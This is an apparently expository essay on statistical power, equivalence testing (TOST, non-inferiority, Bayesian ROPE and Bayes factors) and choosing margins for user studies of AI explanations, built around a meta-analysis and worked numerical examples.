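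The comparison of explanation types has the same weakness. Feature highlighting had an SMD of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19), similar cases 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27), and counterfactual explanations −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21). The differences were not significant, and Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance. But the intervals are wide enough to allow differences larger than the pooled benefit. The estimates are also unstable, since Haag's 2024 analysis put counterfactual explanations at 0.17 and similar cases at 0.18.

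### Why some settings may have larger benefits

An individual explanation can add more or less than the average of 0.09. I² estimates the percentage of variation between results that goes beyond sampling error. It was 86% for comparisons against no support and 50% for comparisons against AI-only support. About half of the variation in the AI-only comparisons is therefore what chance alone would produce, and the rest reflects real differences between tasks, explanations, participants or methods.

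The pooled estimate's standard error gives a rough idea of how much the true effects vary. It is about 0.038, based on 68 comparisons, since many studies tested several explanations. If all comparisons had equal weight, their results would have a standard deviation of 0.038 × √68, or about 0.31. Half of that variance comes from differences between the true effects, so the true effects would have a standard deviation of 0.31 × √0.5, or roughly 0.2. If they were also normally distributed, explanations would reduce accuracy in about a third of settings. The benefit would exceed an SMD of 0.2 in nearly 30% of settings and 0.5 in about 2%.

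The spread may be narrower than that, because Haag found that five unusual comparisons produced most of the heterogeneity. Without them, the pooled SMD is 0.10 and I² drops to 15%, which by the same calculation puts the standard deviation of true effects near 0.1. Only about one setting in seven would then have a benefit above 0.2. But removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, and chance alone would push about three of 68 comparisons past Haag's cut-off, so it is unclear which estimate of the spread is right.

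Nobody knows which settings have the larger benefits. Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task. A description of hypothetical changes might help someone exploring how a system behaves, but only distract someone who has to classify cases quickly. The pooled studies cannot test this well, because most did not report possible influences such as users' knowledge of AI or their trust in the system, or varied too little to compare.

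A team with an unusual task or a new kind of explanation therefore should not treat 0.09 as a forecast, because explanations could help a lot in its setting. But SMDs as large as 0.5 compared with AI-only support appear to be rare, so the team would need a reason specific to its setting to plan for one.

### What typical samples can detect

The next table is an illustrative calculation, not a count of real studies. It assumes a comparison of two equally sized groups, with one score per person and a two-sided test at the 0.05 level.

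| People per group | Power for an SMD of 0.09 | Power for 0.2 | Power for 0.5 | Smallest observed SMD that is significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 7% | 19% | 0.94 |
| 23 | 6% | 10% | 38% | 0.59 |
| 50 | 7% | 17% | 70% | 0.40 |
| 100 | 10% | 29% | 94% | 0.28 |
| 200 | 15% | 51% | over 99% | 0.20 |
| 500 | 30% | 88% | over 99% | 0.12 |
| 1,940 | 80% | over 99% | over 99% | 0.06 |

With 50 people per group, a study has 7% power to detect the benefit of an average explanation. It would give a significant result 5% of the time even if explanations had no effect, so it hardly helps to distinguish an average benefit from none. An observed effect must be about 0.4 to be significant, which is more than four times the pooled estimate. If the true effect were average, any significant benefit would therefore be a large overestimate.

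The first two rows of the table are realistic for research on how people use computers. Caine (2016), as cited in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026), reported a median of 20 participants and a 75th percentile of 46 for user studies at CHI, the leading conference in that field. Those figures cover all kinds of user studies, including interviews and usability tests not designed to compare two groups.

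Studies of explanations are often larger. Rong and colleagues found that between-participant studies usually start at around 30 participants, and the two largest they mention had 1,070 people in three conditions and 1,250 people in five. If the groups were equal in size, even these two studies had less than 25% power to detect an SMD of 0.09, and neither had 80% power for an SMD of 0.2. A study with 30 participants in two equal groups has 80% power only if the SMD is at least about 1, which would be a 13-point benefit in the worked example.

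Low power also helps explain why the literature looks contradictory. Haag observed that some studies report improvements while others find negligible or negative effects. Suppose that true effects vary around 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the wider of the two estimates above, and that every study has 50 people per group. About 14% of the studies would then find a significant benefit, 4% would find significant harm, and 82% would find no significant effect. Much of this apparent disagreement would be sampling error.

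The number of studies that find a significant benefit depends on their sample sizes as well as on how much explanations help. Rong and colleagues sorted findings into positive effects and "non-positive" ones, a category that combines harmful, mixed and non-significant results. They concluded from the counts that it is unclear whether explanations improve trust and usability. But when power is low, most real benefits are counted as non-positive. A meta-analysis avoids this problem by averaging the effects, including those too small to be significant.

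### How researchers choose their sample sizes

Most papers don't justify their sample size. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2023) reviewed 220 papers with user studies, published between 2012 and July 2022, and found no justification in 194 of them (88%). They would have accepted even a rule of thumb, a limited budget or consistency with earlier studies. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no power analysis. The other 15 (12%) did, which is close to the share Ortloff and colleagues found in usable security (8 of 74 papers).

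Only 11 of the 220 papers described their work as preliminary or exploratory, in which case a power analysis may not be needed. In 150 papers the conclusions referred to people or users in general, and 127 of these gave no justification for the sample size. Some sample sizes may have been chosen for good reasons that were not reported.

Papers with a justification had larger samples, with a correlation of 0.18 (p = 0.008). Peters and Carman also tested whether larger samples went with broader conclusions among the quantitative papers. The correlation was 0.17 (p = 0.061), which they report as no evidence of an association, and they infer that many of the broad claims lacked support. But this correlation is almost the same as the first and comes from 126 papers instead of 220. It became significant (p = 0.027) when they left out papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. Their concern about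 broad claims may still be right, but the non-significant result is poor evidence for it.

Whether a paper justifies its sample size doesn't determine whether the sample is large enough. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* tested whether people notice a difference when developers improve a language model's ability to reason about what others think. A power analysis for a chosen effect size required 37 people in one group and 30 in the other, and the study used 50 in each. The paper also justifies its sample size by saying it is larger than most at CHI, but that comparison gives no information about power, since most studies at the conference could be underpowered.

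Even a careful power analysis covers only the effect that the researchers planned for. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested models that first identify concepts a person would recognise, then base their predictions on those concepts. A simulation showed that 340 participants, 85 in each of four conditions, would give 82% power to detect a small three-way interaction, in which the effect of the support on people's accuracy depends on both the true answer and the model's accuracy. For a difference of 0.09 in average accuracy between two groups, 85 people per group would give about 9% power.

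The same study also had uneven exclusions across groups, a problem that a larger sample cannot fix. In its second experiment, the researchers excluded 209 of 551 participants. Of the 196 people who failed an attention check, 130 were in the group without AI support, possibly because they were not used to reading text on the screen and missed the instructions. The researchers kept recruiting until every group had at least 85 eligible people, which preserved the planned power. But if the checks removed inattentive people more thoroughly from one group than from the others, the groups were no longer fully comparable. For this reason, Haag's ratings count exclusions after random assignment as a source of bias.

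Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 papers on explainable AI that included user studies. They found that most of the studies were not reproducible, bore little resemblance to real use, and lacked a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations. A placebo explanation looks like a real one but carries no useful information, so comparing the two shows whether people respond to an explanation's content or merely to its presence. Without a baseline, a study cannot measure the benefit of explanations, however large its sample.

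Most explanation methods are never tested on people, so they have no human study whose power could be calculated. Suh and colleagues found such tests in only 0.7% of papers on explainable AI. They also read 237 relevant papers whose titles or abstracts used terms such as "user evaluation", and 109 of these did not test the method on people. Of the other 128, 13 did not report the number of participants and three gave only an approximate figure. Readers cannot calculate power for those 13 papers, even if they know which effect size they care about. Some of the remaining studies had only two or three experts.

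Suh and colleagues also criticise the questions in many of these studies. Participants often said whether they thought a method was explainable, or chose between the new method and an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors. Such a study can reach high power with few people because the difference is large, but it does not show that the new method helps people make better decisions.

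### How many studies are underpowered?

None of these surveys counts underpowered studies. Peters and Carman found 111 papers without a power analysis, but some of those papers may have had large samples. Counting the underpowered studies would require an assumed effect size and each study's group sizes, design and statistical test.

In 2020, Card and colleagues came closer to counting underpowered studies, in research on language technology. They found that most studies in which people rate the output of language systems had too few raters or items to detect small differences between models. They based this on assumed variances and did not recalculate power for each published study. For automatic benchmarks, they used improvements reported in earlier papers to estimate the power of individual comparisons, and predicted adequate power for only 46% of them. These results are now mainly of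 historical interest, since they concern models from before 2020 and the study did not test explanations.

In *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies*, Groß (2020) took sample sizes from a review of studies published in this neighbouring field between 2006 and 2016. He calculated the highest power each study could have had if it had used its whole sample for one comparison between two groups. Roughly half of the studies reached 80% power for an SMD of 0.5, and almost none did for an SMD of 0.2.

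Studies with low power reported larger effects, so Groß extended that trend to studies with full power to estimate the true average effect in the field. This gave an SMD of 0.26, about half the smallest effect that the better-powered studies could reliably detect. Many papers ran several tests, and correcting for this reduced the share of significant results among the 431 tests he examined from 54% to 38%. He could extract usable tests from only 54 of the 123 papers that stated a sample size, so the tests come from the papers with the most complete reporting.

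Nobody appears to have published a similar count for interpretability, but Haag's totals set a minimum for the number of underpowered comparisons in that meta-analysis. A two-group comparison needs 786 people in total for 80% power to detect an SMD of 0.2. Haag counts 7,706 participants across 68 comparisons with AI-only support, after dividing each shared control group among the comparisons that used it. Counting the full control group in every comparison would at most double the total, to about 15,400, if the groups within each study were about the same size. That total is enough for at most 19 comparisons of 786 people, so at least 49 of the 68 (72%) were underpowered for an SMD of 0.2.

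By the same reasoning, at least 65 of the 68 were underpowered for the pooled effect of 0.09. Detecting an SMD of 0.5 requires only 126 people, and the totals do not show how many of the 68 were that large. The average comparison had 113 participants by Haag's count and somewhat more with full control groups, so many could have detected an effect of that size and many could not.

These limits apply only to the studies that Haag pooled. Those studies may not be typical, because he required a control group and a usable standard deviation, and many published studies lack one or the other. Within-participant studies can reach the same power with far fewer people, and studies with a handful of experts may have almost no power. The share of underpowered studies is unknown for both of these groups and for studies in which people predict a model's output.

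## How can a study show that a method makes no useful difference?

A study can show that an effect is too small to matter, but not that it is exactly zero, because the data will always be consistent with some very small effect too. Before collecting data, the researchers choose an *equivalence margin*, the range within which they would treat a difference as negligible. They then test whether they can reject every effect outside that range. If the team in the worked example would ignore any change in accuracy smaller than five percentage points, its margin runs from −5 to +5 points.

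### Two one-sided tests

The standard method is called *two one-sided tests* (TOST). It comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that about as much of it reaches the bloodstream as with the original. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, set out the method for such studies, and Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, adapted it for psychologists. TOST reverses the burden of proof of an ordinary significance test by starting from two null hypotheses that both describe a large effect:

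- Explanations lower accuracy by 5 points or more.
- Explanations raise accuracy by 5 points or more.

Each has its own test statistic:

**t against the lower bound = (observed difference + 5) / standard error**

**t against the upper bound = (observed difference − 5) / standard error**

The team declares equivalence only if it rejects both hypotheses at the 0.05 level. With 50 people per group, that requires a t-value of at least 1.66 against the lower bound and at most −1.66 against the upper bound. The observed gap was 2 points and the standard error was 2.5, so the t-values are 2.8 (p = 0.003) and −1.2 (p = 0.12). The team can rule out a five-point harm but not a five-point benefit, so the result is inconclusive. Papers usually report only the larger p-value, because if it is below 0.05, the smaller one is too.

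With 200 people per group and the same 2-point gap, the standard error falls to 1.25. The test statistic against the upper bound becomes −2.4 (p = 0.008), so the team can conclude that any effect of explanations on average accuracy is smaller than five points.

A result shows equivalence under TOST at the 0.05 level exactly when its 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. That interval runs from about −2.2 to +6.2 points with 50 people per group, and from −0.1 to +4.1 with 200. The level is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error. The overall chance of wrongly concluding equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true effect cannot lie beyond both bounds at once.

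Lakens illustrates the method with a failed replication. An earlier experiment had reported that people judge moral offences more harshly after seeing organic food. The replication, with 184 people, found a difference of 0.03 on a seven-point scale. The equivalence margin was 0.48 standard deviations, and both one-sided tests were significant (the larger p-value was 0.004). Lakens converts that margin to 0.384 scale points, but it should be 0.43, given a standard deviation of 0.894. The published test was stricter than intended, and its conclusion also holds with the correct margin.

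A margin stated in the units of the task is safer than one stated in standard deviations. Lakens allows the latter, but Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, object that calculating the margin from the observed standard deviation makes the hypothesis depend on the data, which invalidates the test. The harm in practice seems modest. In the simulations in *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020), the error rate rose above the stated level in large samples, and the test lost a little efficiency in small ones. A bigger problem for user studies is that the standard deviation shrinks as each person judges more outputs, so a margin of 0.4 standard deviations is 5 points with 20 outputs per person but about 3.6 points with 80.

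### High power does not turn a non-significant result into equivalence

Before TOST became standard, drug researchers often concluded that two drugs were equivalent if the difference between them was not significant and the study had at least 80% power to detect a difference as large as the margin. Schuirmann showed that this approach penalises precise studies, but it still appears in research on AI.

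Suppose the observed gap in the worked example is 3 points. With 100 people per group, the gap is not significant (p = 0.09) and power to detect a five-point effect is just over 80%, so the study meets the old rule for equivalence. With 400 per group, the same gap is significant, so the study fails the rule. TOST sensibly reverses these results. The smaller study does not show equivalence, because its 90% interval runs from 0.1 to 5.9 points and includes a five-point benefit. The larger study does, because its interval runs from 1.5 to 4.5 points and excludes a benefit that large.

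The old rule also has an unpredictable error rate. Many of its users believed they would wrongly declare equivalence at most 5% of the time, and others believed at most 20%. Schuirmann calculated a maximum of 6.0% for a small drug trial and 9.6% for a larger one, and this maximum rises toward 20% as trials grow.

### Four possible results

Researchers can run a test for a difference and a test for equivalence on the same data, and both can be significant. The table shows the four combinations of results for a margin of ±5 points.

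| People per group | Observed gap | p-value for "no effect" | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +2 points | 0.42 | −2.2 to +6.2 | Inconclusive |
| 200 | +2 points | 0.11 | −0.1 to +4.1 | Equivalent, no difference detected |
| 800 | +2 points | 0.001 | +1.0 to +3.0 | A real but negligible benefit |
| 50 | +7 points | 0.006 | +2.8 to +11.2 | A benefit, possibly a useful one |

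Three of the four studies observed the same gap, but a paper that reported only whether the gap was significant would label the results from the 50-person and 200-person groups "no effect" and those from the 800-person groups "explanations help". For a team with a five-point margin, the two larger studies lead to the same conclusion, and the smallest is inconclusive. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend that authors state the margin prominently and justify it, because "equivalent" has no meaning without one.

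Careless work usually hides real differences, which makes an ordinary test less likely to succeed but can help TOST, and adding participants does not fix this. If participants in both groups click at random, both groups average 50% and the study will find them equivalent, however good the explanations are. Lakens calls this an inherent asymmetry between demonstrating an effect and demonstrating its absence, and thinks a sceptic's only remedy is independent replication. A user study can at least include attention checks and some items that anyone who used the explanation would get right.

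### How many participants equivalence requires

If the true difference is zero, the number of people needed per group is approximately:

**n per group = 2 × (z for significance + z for power)² / margin²**

The margin is in standard deviations. The formula has the same form as the one for an ordinary test, but both z values change. The significance value is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because each test is one-sided. For 80% power, the power value is 1.28 instead of 0.84 because the study can fail at either bound, so the 20% risk of failure is split between them. The numerator is about 17.1, compared with 15.7 for an ordinary test.

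The next table gives the sample for 80% power. The last column uses 0.09, the pooled benefit in Haag's meta-analysis, as the true difference.

| Margin (SD) | Margin in the worked example | Ordinary test, true effect equal to the margin | Equivalence test, true difference zero | Equivalence test, true difference 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 points | 99 | 108 | 133 |
| 0.3 | 3.75 points | 175 | 191 | 282 |
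| 0.2 | 2.5 points | 393 | 429 | 1,022 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 points | 1,570 | 1,713 | about 124,000 |

An equivalence test needs a larger sample if the method has a small real effect than if it has none, because the effect brings the truth closer to one of the bounds and the required sample depends on the remaining distance. If explanations truly add 2 points, showing that they add less than 5 takes 215 people per group, compared with 108 if they add nothing. Lakens writes that equivalence tests need slightly larger samples than ordinary tests, which is true only if the method has no effect. A team that expects a small benefit should account for it when choosing a sample size, or it will probably get an inconclusive result.

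Small studies may be unable to show equivalence at all. With 50 people per group and a margin of 5 points, a study could show equivalence only if the observed gap were smaller than about 0.85 points, which happens just 27% of the time even if explanations do nothing. With a margin of 2.5 points, the 90% interval would be wider than the whole range from −2.5 to 2.5, so even an observed gap of zero would not show equivalence. A study would need at least about 135 people per group to show equivalence within that margin, and most of the user studies in the previous section were smaller.

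### Testing one side only

Many decisions depend on only one bound. Each of the following questions needs a single one-sided test, which is the same as checking one end of the 90% interval.

**Can the team rule out a useful benefit?** If explanations are expensive to produce, the team may want to drop them unless they help by at least 5 points. To rule out a benefit that large, the upper end of the interval must be below +5, however far the lower end extends. Lakens notes that this test alone would have answered the main question in the replication of the organic food experiment, because the original claim was that judgements become harsher.

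Sometimes the team only needs to know that accuracy does not suffer, perhaps because a regulation requires explanations or users like them. A *non-inferiority test* checks this by requiring the lower end of the interval to be above the largest acceptable loss. In the worked example with 50 people per group, the lower end is −2.2, so the method passes if the acceptable loss is 5 points and narrowly fails if it is 2 points. A non-inferiority test uses only one of the two tests in TOST, so it succeeds whenever TOST does and sometimes when TOST does not, as *Blinded sample size re-estimation in equivalence testing* (2019) explains.

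**Does the benefit exceed a minimum?** A significant result shows only that the benefit is above zero. In a *minimum-effect test*, the null hypothesis is that the benefit is at most 5 points, and the team rejects it if the lower end of the interval is above +5. The study that observed a 7-point gap with 50 people per group fails this test because its interval starts at +2.8. It would have needed a gap of about 9.2 points to pass. With 200 people per group, it would have needed about 7.1.

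Ruling out a harm can take a much smaller sample than ruling out a benefit. Suppose the true benefit is 0.09 standard deviations, about 1.1 points in the worked example. Ruling out a harm of 2.5 points takes about 150 people per group, because the true effect is 3.6 points from that bound. Ruling out a benefit of 2.5 points takes more than 1,000 per group, because the true effect is only 1.4 points from that bound. A team that wants to keep explanations for other reasons only has to rule out harm, so it needs far fewer participants than a team that wants to show they are useless.

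Researchers have to choose among these tests before seeing the data, because otherwise they can pick whichever bound the interval happens to clear. The acceptable harm and the smallest useful benefit can differ in size, and TOST works equally well with a margin from −2 to +5, for example.

### A human evaluation built around an equivalence test

Some claims about AI are claims of equivalence. An adversarial example is an image altered to make a computer vision model misclassify it. People who develop these attacks often say that humans cannot see the alteration, meaning that altered images look as real as unaltered ones. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for testing this on people. The study does not concern explanations, but its design would suit any claim that two conditions are practically the same.

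Each participant rated 50 real and 50 altered images on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The two sets counted as equivalent if their average ratings differed by less than 0.2 points. The researchers derived this margin, and a sample of 50 people per attack, by drawing millions of random subsets of participants from three initial experiments and measuring how much the average rating of real images varied. Because each person saw a random selection of images, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model and ran TOST on the estimated difference.

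The procedure also guards against careless participants, who could make altered images seem realistic. People had to pass a colour blindness test, pick out the altered image in at least five of six pairs, and pay attention to six check items hidden among the others. In the first experiment, 38 of 128 recruits failed one of these checks.

None of the six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested came close to passing the equivalence test. Across 346 participants, the gap between real and altered images ranged from about 1.1 points (0.59 against −0.52) to about 2.7. The test against the upper bound gave p = 1.000 for every attack.

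The paper takes the six failed equivalence tests as significant evidence that people can see the alterations. A failed equivalence test does not by itself show a difference, because the study may only have been too small. Inferring a difference from it is like reading a non-significant difference as "no difference". The paper's conclusion is still correct here, because a one-sided p-value of 1.000 means that the opposite test, a minimum-effect test of whether the gap exceeds 0.2, would have a p-value near zero.

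The sample size is harder to defend. Fazlija and colleagues chose 50 people because averages from groups of that size were stable, rather than calculating the power of the equivalence test. The gaps were so large that this did not affect the result. If a future attack produced images that looked almost real, 50 people might be too few to confirm it.

### Reporting the smallest margin that the data support

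Teams often disagree about the margin, and a result for one margin is of little use to a team that prefers another. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, propose reporting the smallest margin for which the data show equivalence, instead of testing a fixed one. In the worked example, that margin is 6.2 points with 50 people per group and 4.1 points with 200. Each value is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval.

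Critics of this practice point out that a study always passes a margin calculated from its own data, so passing proves nothing. An exact repetition of the study would pass the same margin only about half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the reported number is an upper limit on the size of the effect, not a test result, and that a procedure that produces such limits is right in at least 95% of studies. Readers can use the limit directly in their own decisions. After the larger study, for example, someone who drops the explanations can be at least 95% confident that reviewers will lose at most about 41 correct judgements in every 1,000.

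The guarantee holds only if the researchers fix the confidence level in advance, not if they look at the limits for several levels and report the most attractive one. Koobs and Koning offer a method that lets researchers choose the level after seeing the limits. Their method uses a newer measure of evidence called the e-value and also makes results from independent studies easy to combine.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' outputs, already reports its results this way. For one effect, estimated at −0.09 standard deviations, it states that the data rule out effects of 0.17 or more. It calls these figures "exclusion bounds" and avoids the word "equivalent" because nobody chose the margin beforehand. Where a bound is larger than any defensible margin, such as 0.43 in one replication, it treats the result as inconclusive. User studies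 of explanations could easily do the same, since anyone who can calculate a confidence interval can report the bound.

### Is the average benefit of explanations negligible?

Lakens notes that for narrow margins, usually only a meta-analysis has enough power. The 90% interval around Haag's estimate of 0.09 runs from about 0.03 to 0.15, which is inside a margin of ±0.2, and the larger TOST p-value is about 0.002. The estimate is also significantly above zero, so with this margin the average benefit is real but negligible. In the worked example, this benefit would be between 0.3 and 1.9 points of accuracy.

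Leaving out the studies at high risk of bias makes the benefit non-significant but does not change the equivalence result, because the 90% interval (about 0.01 to 0.13) still excludes an average benefit of 0.2.

The answer depends on the margin. With a margin of ±0.1, the full estimate gives a p-value of about 0.4, so the data don't show whether the average benefit is smaller than that. A team that considers a gain of 1.25 points worthwhile has no answer yet. The estimates for individual types of explanation are also less certain. Feature highlighting is equivalent to AI-only support within ±0.2, but the estimate for similar cases is too imprecise to show equivalence. The interval for counterfactual explanations ends too close to the lower bound to tell from the published figures whether they are equivalent.

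A negligible average also does not imply a negligible effect in every setting. The interval from 0.03 to 0.15 describes the uncertainty about the mean of the true effects, not their spread. It would keep shrinking as researchers added studies, even if explanations helped greatly in some settings and did harm in others. Under the two estimates of the spread from the previous section, between 64% and 86% of settings would have a true effect within ±0.2. With the wider spread, most settings outside that range would have a larger benefit, but about 7% of all settings would have a larger harm. Haag writes that the estimate "does not generalise uniformly across settings".

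Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average within a single study. Suppose half of the AI's outputs are wrong, and explanations make people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any output. People then do 10 points better on the correct outputs and 10 points worse on the wrong ones, so their total accuracy does not change. A large enough study would find accuracy equivalent with and without explanations, even though explanations made people worse at catching errors. If the method is meant to help people catch errors, the equivalence test should use error detection as its outcome.

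### Bayesian alternatives

TOST limits how often researchers wrongly declare equivalence, but it does not give the probability that the effect is negligible. Bayesian methods can give this probability. They combine a *prior*, a distribution that describes which effects are plausible before the study, with the data to obtain a *posterior*, which describes which effects are plausible afterwards. Researchers use these methods to assess equivalence in two main ways.

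One method compares the *highest density interval* (HDI), the shortest interval that contains 95% of the posterior, with the margin, which Bayesians call the *region of practical equivalence* (ROPE). Researchers declare equivalence if the interval lies entirely inside the region, declare a relevant difference if it lies entirely outside, and otherwise suspend judgement.

The other method calculates a *Bayes factor*, which measures how much the data change the odds that the effect is inside the margin rather than outside it. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the odds of a negligible effect are ten times what they were before the study. Researchers often require a value of at least 3 or 10. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) shows how to calculate the Bayes factor from the same simulated posterior values that the ROPE method uses.

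They can still lead to different conclusions. The next table applies both to the worked example with 50 people per group, a 2-point gap and a margin of ±5. It uses two bell-shaped priors centred on zero. Large effects are rare under the narrow prior, while effects of 10 points are unremarkable under the wide one.

| Prior (standard deviation) | Probability of a negligible effect before the study | Probability afterwards | 95% posterior interval | Bayes factor for a negligible effect |
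|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (2.5 points) | 95% | 99% | −2.5 to +4.5 | 4 |
| Wide (10 points) | 38% | 90% | −2.9 to +6.6 | 14 |

With the narrow prior, the ROPE method supports a conclusion of equivalence, but the Bayes factor is below 10. With the wide prior, the ROPE method is inconclusive, but the Bayes factor reaches 10. These results are compatible because the posterior shows what to believe after the study, while the Bayes factor shows how much evidence the study contributed. Somebody who was already 95% sure that the effect was negligible learned little from the study. A single Bayes factor or posterior interval is hard to interpret without knowing the prior, so a paper that relies on either should show the result for several priors.

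Statisticians disagree about which method to recommend. *Decisions about equivalence* (2023) compared TOST, the ROPE method and the Bayes factor in simulations with 50 to 500 people per group. A synopsis of the study, *Preprint* on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, reports that TOST and the ROPE method never declared equivalence in the smaller samples, and generally needed more than 250 people per group to be useful with margins of 0.2 or 0.3. It also reports that the Bayes factor detected equivalence more often but produced more false declarations of equivalence. The synopsis recommends the Bayes factor for studies that cannot recruit many people.

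Campbell and Gustafson argue that this higher error rate explains the whole advantage. They repeated the simulations after adjusting the Bayesian methods so that each wrongly declared equivalence at most 5% of the time. The differences almost disappeared, except that TOST remained somewhat weaker in small samples than a more refined frequentist test. The choice of prior also stopped mattering. Reaching the 5% error rate required Bayes factor thresholds between 4 and 196, depending on the sample size, margin and prior. With 100 people per group and a margin of 0.3, the threshold was 58.

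Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests*, reply that these results matter little in practice because researchers use conventional thresholds. Researchers do use them, which is why the results are concerning. In the worked example, a Bayes factor of 10 with the wide prior corresponds to an observed gap of less than 2.5 points. If explanations have no effect, 68% of studies with 50 people per group would meet that threshold, compared with 27% for TOST. If explanations add 5 points, 16% would still meet it and lead researchers to dismiss a useful method, compared with about 4% for TOST.

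Göppert, Meyen and Franz, in *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes*, repeated the comparison but counted undecided results separately. They found that the Bayes factor was undecided more often when a relevant difference existed than when it did not, which creates a bias towards equivalence overall. Raising the thresholds equally on both sides did not remove this bias. They consider the ROPE method, or the same three-way rule applied to an ordinary confidence interval, better suited to the task.

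When a user study may lead a team to abandon a safety tool or declare one harmless, controlling the error rate seems more important, and TOST or a confidence interval does this without a prior. A Bayesian analysis is most useful when good prior information exists, as it now does for explanations that support classification. With a prior based on Haag's estimate and the spread between settings, a small study could refine the earlier findings.

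## How large must a benefit be to matter?

An equivalence test can show that explanations add less than five percentage points of accuracy, but not whether a four-point gain would matter. That depends on how serious a mistake would be. A team that checks film recommendations may not care about a five-point gain, while a team that checks drug doses may care about a one-point gain. The *smallest effect of interest* is the smallest benefit or harm that would change a decision about using the method, and it should set the equivalence margin. Haag's pooled benefit of 0.09 standard deviations counted as negligible with a margin of ±0.2, but the same data were inconclusive with a margin of ±0.1.

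A significance test does not determine how large a benefit must be to matter, and a claim with no minimum effect is nearly impossible to refute. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* points out that defenders of such a claim can answer every disappointing study by saying that the true effect must be a little smaller.

### Working out the margin from costs

When a method takes money or time to use, the smallest useful benefit is the one that makes up for them. The chapter describes a cost-benefit analysis of cognitive training for drivers over 75. Training cost $247.50 per driver, the probability of an accident was 7.1%, and an accident cost $22,000. The analysis found that training everyone would still be worthwhile if it reduced collisions by 25%, and the chapter suggests 25% as the smallest effect of interest. Those three figures alone give a lower break-even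 point, because the cost of training is only about 16% of the expected accident cost of $1,562 per driver. The 25% presumably depends on further assumptions, which anyone who adopts it as a margin should check.

The same reasoning works for explanations. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 AI outputs a month, and 50 of them contain a serious error. Explanations add a minute of reading per output, which costs $1 in reviewers' time, or $1,000 a month. Each serious error that reviewers miss costs $400 to put right. The explanations pay for themselves if reviewers catch 2.5 more errors a month, which is 5% of the 50. In general:

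**break-even gain = extra cost per output / (share of outputs with a serious error × cost of a missed error)**

Here the smallest benefit that matters is $1 / (0.05 × $400), or 0.05. The outcome is the share of serious errors that a reviewer catches, not overall accuracy. If explanations also lead reviewers to reject more correct outputs, the team has to add the cost of those false alarms to the $1.

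Suppose each participant in the team's study sees 20 outputs with serious errors, mixed with correct ones, and individual catch rates have a standard deviation of 12.5 points. The last column of the table gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of ruling out a break-even benefit if explanations have no effect.

| Cost of a missed error | Break-even gain in errors caught | In standard deviations | People per group |
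|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 5 points | 0.4 | 78 |
| $800 | 2.5 points | 0.2 | 310 |
| $2,000 | 1 point | 0.08 | 1,933 |
| $20,000 | 0.1 points | 0.008 | about 193,000 |

Doubling the cost of a missed error halves the margin and quadruples the required sample. A two-sided equivalence test needs almost 40% more people than the one-sided test assumed here. If a missed error could cost millions, no feasible user study could rule out every benefit worth having. An inconclusive result would then be a poor reason either to drop the tool or to keep it, because the study could miss a worthwhile benefit or an equally expensive harm. The team would have to act on its best estimate of the effect from earlier research and its own data.

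The margin stops shrinking if reviewers' time is limited, because the tool then has to be better than other uses of that time. Suppose an ordinary review takes five minutes and catches 70% of serious errors. The 1,000 minutes spent on explanations each month would be enough for second reviews of 200 outputs. On average, those outputs contain ten serious errors, three of which the first reviewer missed. An independent second reviewer would catch about two of the three, a gain of roughly four points. The explanations then have to add more than four points, however much a missed error costs. If both reviewers tend to overlook the same errors, second reviews catch fewer of them and the explanations don't need to add as much.

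The inputs to this method are guesses, and they are least reliable for the errors that matter most. A team that misjudges the cost of a missed error by a factor of ten will misjudge the required sample by a factor of a hundred. A developer also has a reason to prefer a wider margin, because it pays for the reading time while the public may bear much of the damage from a missed error. Even so, the calculation makes the assumptions visible, so a critic can replace $400 with another figure and work out the new margin.

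### When nobody can put a price on a missed error

Medical researchers often ask experts and patients instead. *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* recommends planning a trial around a difference that at least one key stakeholder group considers "realistic or important". These two criteria can lead to very different trials, and only importance can justify a margin. For example, a ten-point gain from explanations is important but unrealistic, and a realistic gain of one point may be too small to matter.

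Experts also disagree about suitable margins, or don't record their reasons. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* examined 114 trials, each of which needed a margin for how much worse a new treatment could acceptably be. It found a justification for the margin in 62 trials (54%) and none in 24 (21%); the rest had too little documentation to tell. Of the 62, 49 argued that the difference was clinically unimportant, and 30 of those relied on clinicians' judgement. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* notes that a field typically has no clear consensus on a suitable margin. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) adds that even previously agreed values can be hard to find, because protocols and articles rarely state them.

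A user study can at least make the question concrete. Before seeing any results, the reviewers who would use the tool can say how many more errors it must catch in every hundred to be worth an extra minute per output. The people missed errors would affect should answer too. If the answers range from one to ten, the researchers can report the result for margins of one and ten.

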